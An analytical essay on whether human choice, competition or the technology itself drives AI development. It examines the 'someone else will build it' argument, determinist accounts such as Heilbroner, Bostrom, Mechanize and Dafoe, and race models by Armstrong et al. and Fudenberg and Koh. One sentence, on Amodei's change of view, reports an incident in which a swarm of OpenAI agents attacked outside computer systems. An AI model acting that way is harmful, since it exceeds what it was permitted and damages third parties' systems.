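# Who directs the development of AI: human choice, competition and the technology itself

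## The question and the three usual answers

People who develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often defend their work by saying that if they did not build the technology, someone else would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He added that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, making a similar argument in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

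Opponents of AI development often accept the premise. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that if OpenAI shut down, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other company or nation would cause the same disaster. It concludes that the race has to stop everywhere at once. Amodei starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that his company should keep building. Because people draw such different conclusions from the premise, it matters exactly what it claims.

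"Someone else will build it" contains four claims. The first is that the technology will exist sooner or later. The second is that it will exist at about the same date even if this developer holds back. The third is that what someone else builds will be much the same, with the same safeguards and uses. The fourth is that the developer's restraint would change nothing.

Suppose two firms are developing a doorbell camera that recognises faces. The leading firm decides not to sell it and publishes its reasons. Its rival releases one two years later, but by then town councils have read those reasons and permit only a version that keeps no record of passers-by. The face-recognising doorbell still arrives, as everybody predicted, but the first firm's restraint has helped to delay it and change its design. The rival could easily have been only a month behind, with councils paying no attention, and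 released an identical doorbell. Even if the doorbell was bound to arrive, we would need to know how far behind the rival was and who was paying attention to tell whether the first firm's restraint made a difference.

*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) gives a real, though looser, example. Over about fifteen years, smartphones came to seem a fact of life. Then evidence accumulated that they harmed teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the United States began to ban them. The bans did not undo the smartphone's invention, so the example is relevant to the claim about form and use but hardly at all to the claim about timing.

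Amodei does not hold all four claims. He agrees on arrival and timing, since he thinks that AI was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor and that rivals would be nearly as fast. He disagrees on form. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it. As for effect, he founded Anthropic in the belief that its example would lower the risk from the whole industry, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company speeds up the others, one that held back would presumably slow them a little.

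"Someone else will build it, so it had better be us" is an argument only if it matters who builds it. If it does matter, the decision to build has consequences, and the developer has to answer for them. A developer that makes this argument cannot also claim, in the same defence, that nothing depends on its choice.

The importance of a delay also depends on the timescale. A year is negligible when measured from the invention of the transistor, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. On that scale, "nearly as fast" might leave out most of what is at stake.

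### Three answers

Who or what directs the development of AI? One common answer is that the builders do. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in September 2026 that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it can train its models safely, and that each can act on this by itself (TimesLIVE, *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears*, 2026). Leach, a critic of the industry, agrees that the builders have this power but deplores how they use it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) traces the pursuit of ever larger general-purpose models to choices by powerful people at a small number of companies. Scholars of technology mostly favour a broader answer called social shaping, which holds that interests, institutions and choices decide which technologies people build and in what form. On that view, the builders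 are only some of the people who matter. Karpf takes a similar position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, that emerging technology bends toward money, and that regulation changes where the money is.

Others hold that the technology decides, a view called technological determinism. On this view, technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology, so the most people can do is adapt. Amodei's January essay leans this way when he writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges spontaneously from data and computing power. Fuller versions include those of the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the start-up Mechanize. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the strong form of determinism does not fit much of human history. Determinism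 is a minority position among academic specialists, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), but it is close to the default in public life. Even Bernie Sanders, a senator critical of the AI companies, describes AI as a force acting on society from outside.

Competition is the answer that AI executives now give most often. As with determinism, nobody seems free to stop, but for a different reason. In a race, each developer goes faster, or takes more risk, than it would if its rivals did not. Every developer might prefer a slower pace and still expect to lose too much by slowing down alone. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TIME that AI teams had several times had to cut corners to launch before a competitor. Formal models can help determine whether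 a race really leaves developers no choice. Unlike determinism, though, this answer attributes the pressure to an arrangement among people, who can sometimes change it together even when none of them can change it alone.

### Who decides, and about what

People decide whether to start a particular training run or release a particular model, but nobody decides about AI as a whole. Frontier labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, make most of these decisions. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Leach warns that the word "lab" can mislead, because these firms have close ties to the largest technology companies and much of their research serves products.

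A training run is a long computation on many specialised chips, during which a model acquires its abilities from data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) explains that the main stage, pretraining, is also the slowest and most expensive. Release means making the model available to people outside the company. A firm can train a model and then withhold it or use it only for its own research, which is why Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before training and before internal use, as well as before commercial release. "Building it" therefore covers several decisions, and a rival's progress may put much more pressure on one of them than on another.

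Restraint can also be either unilateral or set by a common rule. In unilateral restraint, one developer or state slows or stops while its rivals remain free to continue. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next main model by at least six weeks. Meta did it on a smaller scale. In Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and he described this as ordinary day-to-day work. A common rule limits speed or risk for every competitor at once. Amodei's September proposal contains both kinds. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, while companies and governments would act together to set shared limits on the rate of progress. He called the aim pacing, meaning slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work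 can keep up, without stopping development.

"Someone else will build it" is an objection only to unilateral restraint. Even if all four claims are true of each developer acting alone, the developers together, or a government with authority over all of them, might still be able to change something, because a common rule would bind competitors too. Bessent's remark about China applies the same objection to states, which compete with no authority over them. The question is then whether a rule could bind them at all.

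Several groups have some hold on these decisions:

- Researchers control their own labour and what they know. One of them, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic in September 2026 rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI. More than 1,000 employees of major AI firms had signed a petition in July for a mechanism to slow development, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). A single resignation costs a large company little. A thousand would cost it a great deal, but a signature is not a resignation.
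- Executives start and postpone training runs, set release dates and assign staff. During its delay Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from expanding capabilities to safety and related work.
- Boards appoint and dismiss the executives. They may also acquire a duty of inspection: six companies that signed a White House accord on AI agreed to aim for a review of their compliance by an independent board committee by the end of January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.
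- Investors supply the money and can withhold it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and announced its delay eleven days later. So public shareholders do not rule out a delay, or at any rate a short one.
- Chip makers and cloud companies supply the computing power. Leach cites earlier work by Amba Kak and colleagues, who found that nearly every AI start-up and lab depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google to train its systems. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that if nobody could get huge stocks of chips and the energy to run them, the race could not continue at anything like its present pace (openparliament.ca has the transcript).
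- Governments make law, and can restrict exports of chips and of the machines that make them. They can also push for speed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that they compete with the blessing of a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China.

A person who holds a power may be unable to use it without losing it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. This is a conjecture about one man, but it shows why "the builders decide" is too coarse an answer, since an executive may be free to delay a model by six weeks but unable to give it up.

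### Why "we had no choice" is weak evidence

Asking developers whether they had a choice is an unreliable way to find out. Companies that sell AI benefit when customers and legislators think it is unavoidable, as Eisikovits points out, and developers can avoid blame by saying they had no choice. The claim is also hard to check, because a firm that never held back hasn't seen what would have happened if it had.

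Leach's study of six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 shows how convenient it can be to claim that AI is unstoppable. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". Yet industry witnesses also presented AI as so fragile that anything but light regulation might stunt it. Leach calls this a contradiction, but both claims could be true if AI were unstoppable worldwide while one country's industry remained easy to damage. A witness who means this, however, is no longer arguing that law makes no difference, only that it would move the work elsewhere, which is a factual claim that can be investigated.

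Wording can also hide a decision. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines an essay in which Altman says of the methods behind modern AI that "it worked", where he might have said that his company had bet on them and made them work. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that a similar sense of momentum in executives' writing helps to justify huge investment and dismiss caution. Such studies show how the language is useful, but they do not show that it is false, because a convenient belief may also be true.

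A change in Amodei's view of what is possible is more telling. In January 2026 he called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow the technology, and thought only a slight moderation was possible. By September he was writing that the industry must slow down. He gave two reasons, the growing use of AI to build better AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. Both reasons concern the danger, not whether rivals had become easier to restrain. His September plan does rely on coordination, and he still thinks a full stop is infeasible. But the change suggests that "we cannot slow down" had partly meant that the danger did not yet seem great enough to justify slowing down.

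The same caution applies to executives who say they are free to choose their own pace. Zuckerberg's assurance that each lab can set its own safe pace is also an argument against a coordinated slowdown. Statements of helplessness are not always self-serving, since people who want the whole industry halted make them too. Krueger thought the fear of being replaced by a rival was a real motive, alongside the desire for money and, in some people, the wish to create a new species.

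It is better, then, to look at particular decisions and ask four questions about each. The first is who could have decided otherwise, and the answer should be a person or body with a definite power, such as the power to refuse a training run. The second is what they believed about their rivals, for which letters and minutes from the time are better evidence than memoirs. The third is whether they were right, which usually takes the rivals' own records to establish, and those may appear only years later. The letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt about atomic bombs helped start an American project to outrace Germany, which turned out never to have mounted a sustained effort. The fourth is what changed the course, if anything did. A project may have stopped because someone chose restraint or because the money ran out, and only the first case tells us much about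 what restraint can do.

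## Arguments that technology sets its own course, and the replies

Asking who could have decided otherwise assumes that somebody could have. Determinists deny this, at least for the broad course of technology, and they draw most of their evidence from the history of invention rather than from AI in particular.

### An ordered sequence

The classic short defence of the view that technology sets its own course is *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967). Heilbroner took Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives us the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist, and split it into two claims. The first, which is the one that matters for AI, is that technologies develop in a fixed order. The second is that a society's technology shapes how its people organise work.

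Heilbroner argued that people cannot build a machine until they understand the principles behind it and other industries can supply the parts. A steam engine, for example, requires some knowledge of steam and large iron cylinders cast to a close fit, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get. Since knowledge and industrial skill both accumulate slowly, he concluded that the technology of production advances along roughly one path, and that no society can develop nuclear power before electricity. He offered three signs of this: inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, technology makes few sudden leaps, and many scientists would be willing to predict its general capabilities 25 or 50 years ahead. He knew of no empirical studies on the question, and claimed only that the idea was plausible enough to be worth testing.

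These premises give every invention an earliest possible date, but no latest one. Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine many centuries before anybody used steam to drive a mill. Heilbroner thought that Charles Babbage's calculating machine came too early, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that engineers of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. The premises also don't fix the order of two technologies when neither depends on the other. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come before, the peoples of the New World would have escaped massive pandemics.

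Heilbroner conceded much of this himself. Some societies hardly pursue invention, and slave labour seems to discourage the use of machinery. Engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then independently in England, but the system did not become established in either country because government support and market demand were too weak. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. He also thought that determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science had set technical change loose while the means of guiding it were still rudimentary. He wrote that it would remain a problem until there was far more public control over technology than in 1967, so his kind of determinism gives no reason to think that regulating AI is futile.

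### Whether everything possible gets built

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed what he calls the technological completion conjecture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) states that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not depend on the order in which those capabilities arrive. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour decides which corners fill first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. On this view, people eventually reach even neglected capabilities, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

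Applied to AI, the argument is that somebody will eventually build machines that can do nearly all human work, because such machines are possible, they would be an important capability, and research will not stop.

Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even though they continue with other research. Supporters of a permanent ban on advanced AI hope for the second, so quoting the conjecture against them assumes the point in dispute. But they do have to deny the conjecture, because its condition is only that research in general continues, and it would continue under a ban on one field. The image of the sand should also worry them, because breaking the ban gets easier as neighbouring fields progress.

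Sandberg reviewed past technology bans and found none that was completely effective. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. The United States could not contain strong encryption in the 1990s, since code is easy to copy and send abroad. A treaty banning blinding laser weapons came into force in 1998, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. Frontier AI meets conditions of both kinds, since training the largest models takes enormous and conspicuous computing centres, but many companies and states want the result.

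The conjecture also does not specify when a technology will be developed. Bostrom says that it is compatible with an Industrial Revolution at a different time and place, or with none at all, only a slow trickle of invention. It also does not imply that anybody will use a capability once it is obtained. Of the four claims inside "someone else will build it", the conjecture supports only the first, that the technology will exist sooner or later. It is little help to a company deciding whether to train a model next spring, because it would still be true if the model first appeared in 2400.

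### The Mechanize essay

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and its founders make a much bolder claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that whatever anyone now chooses, people will end up with much the same technologies, and will get them in much the same order and by much the same means. They liken civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but barriers only delay it. Their argument has five premises:

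1. Inventors who know nothing of each other often make the same invention at almost the same time.
2. Civilisations without any contact have developed many of the same technologies and institutions.
3. There is therefore often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and people find it soon after it becomes possible.
4. When a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
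5. AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that only assists them.

They conclude that people will inevitably build AI that does every job, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They argue that it should come sooner because it would bring great wealth and medical cures. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job.

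The first premise is well supported. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process the aluminium industry still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and single discoveries were the ones that needed explaining.

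If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would still have had his process in 1886. I know of no better historical support for the belief that a developer who holds back changes nothing. But Hall and Héroult drew on much the same science and could sell to similar industries. Their case shows that one inventor is replaceable while those conditions hold, and it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a law changes them. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out everything that people could have invented and didn't. Inventors with the same purpose don't always arrive at the same design, either. S. C. Gilfillan, whom Heilbroner quotes in support of an orderly sequence, counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive.

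For AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Allan Dafoe explained why such gaps may be short. The main ideas behind neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. Once computing is so cheap that any doctoral student can experiment, somebody is likely to find whatever ideas are still missing, so a breakthrough will probably happen within a certain window. This is a good argument, but two years is about as much extra time as Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk from AI. People's decisions to spend money on chips also partly determine when the window opens.

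### Where civilisations went different ways

To support the second premise, the founders of Mechanize compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who reached them in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples had irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. But Hernán Cortés arrived with ocean-going ships, steel and gunpowder, all of which the Aztecs lacked, so the comparison also shows that one of two converging societies can lag far behind the other.

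Barnett and colleagues also count the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Maya had paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long.

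Maas, a researcher on AI governance, gives other cases of divergence in *No True Scotland*. They include Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing, and the Indus Valley civilisation, which had cities, a script and trade but a more egalitarian social order than other early states. The Indus case is hard to reconcile with the Mechanize founders' claim that certain social structures must emerge at a given stage of development.

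Determinists can answer that many such differences had ordinary technical or economic causes, such as available materials or local needs, or that the paths were dead ends. They can also say that premodern societies are too unlike ours to count. Maas agrees that recent societies teach us more, but he finds no principled way to exclude premodern ones. Even the test of which societies led towards the Industrial Revolution fails, in his view, because historians disagree about whether its main cause was coal, population, manufacturing skill, printing or culture.

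The objection about ordinary causes seems to me about half right. If the carts are missing because there were too few draught animals, then nobody chose to do without carts, and the case is no evidence that people can steer technology. It is still evidence against a single path of development, because different surroundings produced a different result. Evidence of deliberate steering requires cases where people saw an advantage and declined it. Maas separately lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says that many still need much more analysis.

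In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, suspects that the major technological paradigms would appear in any rerun of history, partly because inventors can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. But the number of possible combinations is vast, and whatever gets an early lead, often by accident, tends to keep it. He therefore thinks policy can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies. This fits the evidence better than the Mechanize formula does. Two societies can, for example, both invent writing thousands of years apart, in different scripts, and use it for different things.

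### The step to full automation

Defenders of the fourth premise have to explain why people have largely given up some technologies. Barnett and colleagues say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. They say human cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little.

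Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because anyone can say afterwards that whatever people gave up was not decisive. I think that is a fair criticism of how the founders argue, but the claim itself can be tested. Somebody could rate technologies in advance by the size and speed of their advantages, then check which of them people gave up, though the founders haven't done so. Their other examples are also weaker than they look. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States restricted encryption. In each case, some governments tried to control what people elsewhere remained free to print, build or write. These failures are evidence about unilateral restraint, but they hardly test a rule that governments adopt together.

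They support the fifth premise with the example of cleaning rooms. A worker with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once on their own. This explains why customers would prefer the robot once it was good and cheap enough. It doesn't show when that will be, that every job resembles cleaning, or that the law will allow the replacement. The founders concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, and full automation depends on how the technology is used. A country could have a machine able to teach children and still require human teachers, in which case its economy would not be fully automated.

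Drago believes that AI built to assist people could remain competitive, and compares it to renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar power before it could compete with fossil fuels, and its cost fell as production grew. The comparison shows that subsidies can help a substitute develop sooner, but not that this one will work, and Drago admits he can't guarantee that it will. He also co-founded a company that is developing the kind of AI he recommends, so he has a stake in his forecast, much as the founders of Mechanize do in theirs.

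Another reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, comes from a writer who is more of a determinist than most. It accepts that Britain was bound to lose its empire, but compares how its colonies left. Canada gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The essay argues that how society reaches a highly automated economy matters even if that outcome is inevitable, and that going faster leaves less time to prepare. Delay also does harm, and the essay's examples include the people whom self-driving cars would have saved. The founders of Mechanize would have to weigh the harms of speed against those of delay. They cannot settle the matter by calling automation inevitable, because if they can hasten it, other people can presumably slow it down.

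### Dafoe's synthesis

Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked on determinism as a doctoral student in the early 2010s and published a synthesis of the two views in 2015. It starts from a difference among scholars, which he described to 80,000 Hours. Those who study particular inventors and decisions usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who study long stretches of history usually come closer to determinism, because they see trends that nobody appears to control, such as growth in the energy that civilisations use. He thinks both groups are seeing something real at different scales.

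He uses waves as an analogy. Suppose some scientists explain the movement of water by the wind and others by the stones people throw in. Another scientist notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but can't explain how the Moon causes this. The others would be wrong to dismiss him for that reason, but he still needs to give them a mechanism.

Dafoe explains technology's influence through competition, in a theory he calls military–economic adaptationism. A community can choose its own way of life as long as it can support it economically and defend it. When one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, because otherwise they lose resources to that group. Over centuries this eliminates ways of life that compete badly, even if the people who lived them were content. Dafoe uses the theory to answer an old objection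 to determinism, that technology only offers options, by arguing that military and economic competition forces us to take them.

This does not require constant war, because governments and companies imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and change course before it does. Aircraft designers similarly test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Dafoe admits that this foresight makes the theory harder to test, since a historian could credit the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. People can also be wrong about their rivals. A government that arms against a threat that does not exist is responding to its own belief, so better information might be enough to change its course.

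Dafoe chose Japan as an example of a country that had resisted the pressure for a long time. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled for 200 to 250 years over a feudal society with the samurai at the top. In his telling, they gathered the makers of firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, until the country had lost the technology. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived to demand trade, with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval led to the Meiji Restoration, after which Japan sent people abroad to learn Western industry. By the Second World War it could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

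Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as Western powers chose not to force a different one on it. His argument holds even if the Japanese had only fallen far behind in gunmaking rather than forgotten it completely, and the example is convincing on that point. Dafoe notes that the case is unusually clear, because most countries adapt before anyone has to threaten them. But the same story can also support the view that people direct technology. Japan kept to its choice for some two centuries, which is long for a delay, and that period ended because Americans decided to force a change.

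### Where competition is weak, or a rule binds everyone

If competition makes technology look autonomous, people should have more choice where competition is weaker. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan would have had far less freedom on the steppes of Asia, where invaders could reach it more easily. Dafoe agrees that military competition has declined in the modern era, although governments still act out of fear of losing ground to an adversary. His mechanism also leaves people free to choose between designs that compete equally well. A safeguard that puts a developer at almost no disadvantage should survive even intense competition, while one that puts it at a large disadvantage may not.

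A rule that applies to every competitor changes what competition rewards. Suppose two ferry companies serve the same crossing, and carrying lifeboats slows a ferry. A company that carries them loses passengers to the one that doesn't. If the port authority requires lifeboats on every ferry, the companies still compete on fares and comfort, but neither loses passengers by being safe. The pressure to leave lifeboats behind returns if a third company can sail from a port outside the authority's control. The shoguns were in much the same position, since they could bind Japan's gunmakers but not the US Navy.

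Dafoe's theory predicts that a rule on AI could last if it covered every serious competitor, but would come under pressure from any it left out. The strength of that pressure would depend on how much those competitors gained and how quickly, which formal models of races try to work out. Dafoe's view is less fatalistic than that of the Mechanize founders, who treat economic incentives as almost as fixed as the laws of physics. In his theory, the incentives come from the relationship between rivals, which agreements can change.

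### Who gains from talk of inevitability

Scholars who favour social shaping also object to determinism on political grounds. Dotson (2015) writes that its antidemocratic slant is well recognised, and that researchers have begun to study how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable. Critics of AI companies similarly argue that if citizens hear that AI is inevitable and will have certain properties, they may stop imagining what else it could be.

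Drago thinks the Mechanize founders need to claim that full automation is inevitable in order to recruit. Few people can advance the most capable AI, and they are easier to hire if they believe the work will happen anyway. He adds that anyone who truly thought an outcome inevitable would not need to work for it. This second argument fails because someone can be certain of an outcome and still want it sooner, as Barnett and colleagues say of automation. His recruitment argument is stronger. If enough engineers believe there is no alternative to full automation, fewer of them will try to build one, which makes full automation more likely.

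Dafoe's reply is that reformers need an accurate picture of what they can change. Some changes last, while the system fully counteracts others, so people who overestimate their freedom will waste their effort. Dafoe works at Google DeepMind, which might well benefit if the public thought AI inevitable, but he was defending this view years before he joined. His reply is sound, but it justifies only careful claims about where competition leaves room for choice, not the blanket claim that it leaves none.

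Dafoe advises people to think hard before investing heavily in new infrastructure, because the money and expertise sunk into it make it difficult to change direction later. American cities that spread out around the car, for example, are now hard to make dense and walkable. He also sees promise in developing protective technologies early, just as someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car. But he warns that this requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads, both of which are hard. Sandberg describes a related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, in which the people a technology will affect are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most.

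## How a race changes what its members choose: models and an experiment

Dafoe's theory predicts that competitors will put pressure on anyone who holds back, but not how strong that pressure will be. Economists and game theorists have tried to work that out with models in which each developer does the best it can for itself, given what its rivals do. The result is a Nash equilibrium when no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone, though all of them may dislike the outcome.

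### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, so if the winner chose 0.4, the AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

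Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − 0.2, which is also what overtaking is worth to the follower. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success half as much as its own, so losing is worth 0.5s. Overtaking is better when s − 0.2 is greater than 0.5s, that is, when s is above 0.4. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, the highest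 that gives the follower no reason to overtake, and the probability of disaster is 60 percent.

The same steps work for any lead and any enmity. The follower overtakes when s minus the lead is greater than s(1 − e), or equivalently when s is greater than the lead divided by e. The leader therefore sets its safety at that ratio, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead stays at 0.2 and e is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent. If e is 0.2, the leader takes every precaution and there is no danger. The technology is the same in all three cases, which differ only in how much the teams dislike losing.

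The follower in this model never builds anything, yet it limits how careful the leader can be. A developer that complains that a rival is forcing it to cut corners may be right, but the pressure depends on how close the rival is and how much each side minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. Suppose each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, every team knows all the capabilities, and e is 1. The top team's average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the probability of disaster rises from 67 to 83 percent. This doesn't hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks,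 and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own capability or any rival's, the probability of disaster in the same example is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team that knows a rival is just behind has to cut its safety to stay in front, a pressure that teams without this information don't face.

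We can also use the formula to work out what happens when a team leaves. If one of two teams leaves, the other has no rival and can take every precaution. With three teams, the effect depends on which one leaves. Suppose their capabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65, and e is 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the second team leaves, the lead grows to 0.25 and safety rises to 0.5. If the leader leaves, the new leader is only 0.05 ahead, and safety falls to 0.1. A company in front could cite this as a reason to stay, but by the same reasoning the company in second place should leave. The model also doesn't support the claim that a particular company should win because it is more conscientious, since the model assumes that every team cares about the same things to the same degree.

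### Two firms that watch each other

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. Real companies can watch their rivals and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can do this at every moment. Responding to Amodei's September proposal, they ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

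In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

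What the firms do depends mainly on the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike when firms race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 from its own full-speed development and shrink at a rate of 1 from its rival's, while safety research moves at half of full speed. With those numbers, the firms' behaviour falls into three ranges:

- If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms race. Racing together makes their profits grow faster than pacing together would, by 0.5 per unit of time, and this outweighs the danger. Either firm can secure that growth by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to keep pace for ever would not hold.
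- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace. Both would earn more by pacing together, but a firm that is sure its rival will race does best to race too.
- If the hazard is above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows, a leader at the safe level gains by keeping to it for a while.

The middle range matters most for the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. In the example, the hazard is 0.9, and a firm with a small lead tries keeping to the safe level while its rival races. Once the rival catches up, the firm gives up and races too. Its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would have received by racing from the start, so racing is the better reply. Both firms would have done better if the rival had been willing to hold back too.

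In this range, what happens depends on what the firms expect of each other, rather than on the technology or the market. If both expect a race, both will race, and each will turn out to be right about the other. A historian who later read the rival's files would find a real effort to win, and perhaps a memo saying that the first firm could never be trusted to slow down. So even when a firm was right that its rival was racing, we still need to ask whether the rival raced only because it expected the firm to do the same.

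In the low-hazard range, firms earn more when they all race than when they all pace, so the usual complaint that the race traps them doesn't hold there either, though the race may be very bad for everybody else. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit. If firms also cared about the harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Pacing is possible in more cases when firms are patient and safety research is faster, and in fewer cases when firms start late. If capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle, removing the danger takes such a long pause that the firms prefer to keep racing.

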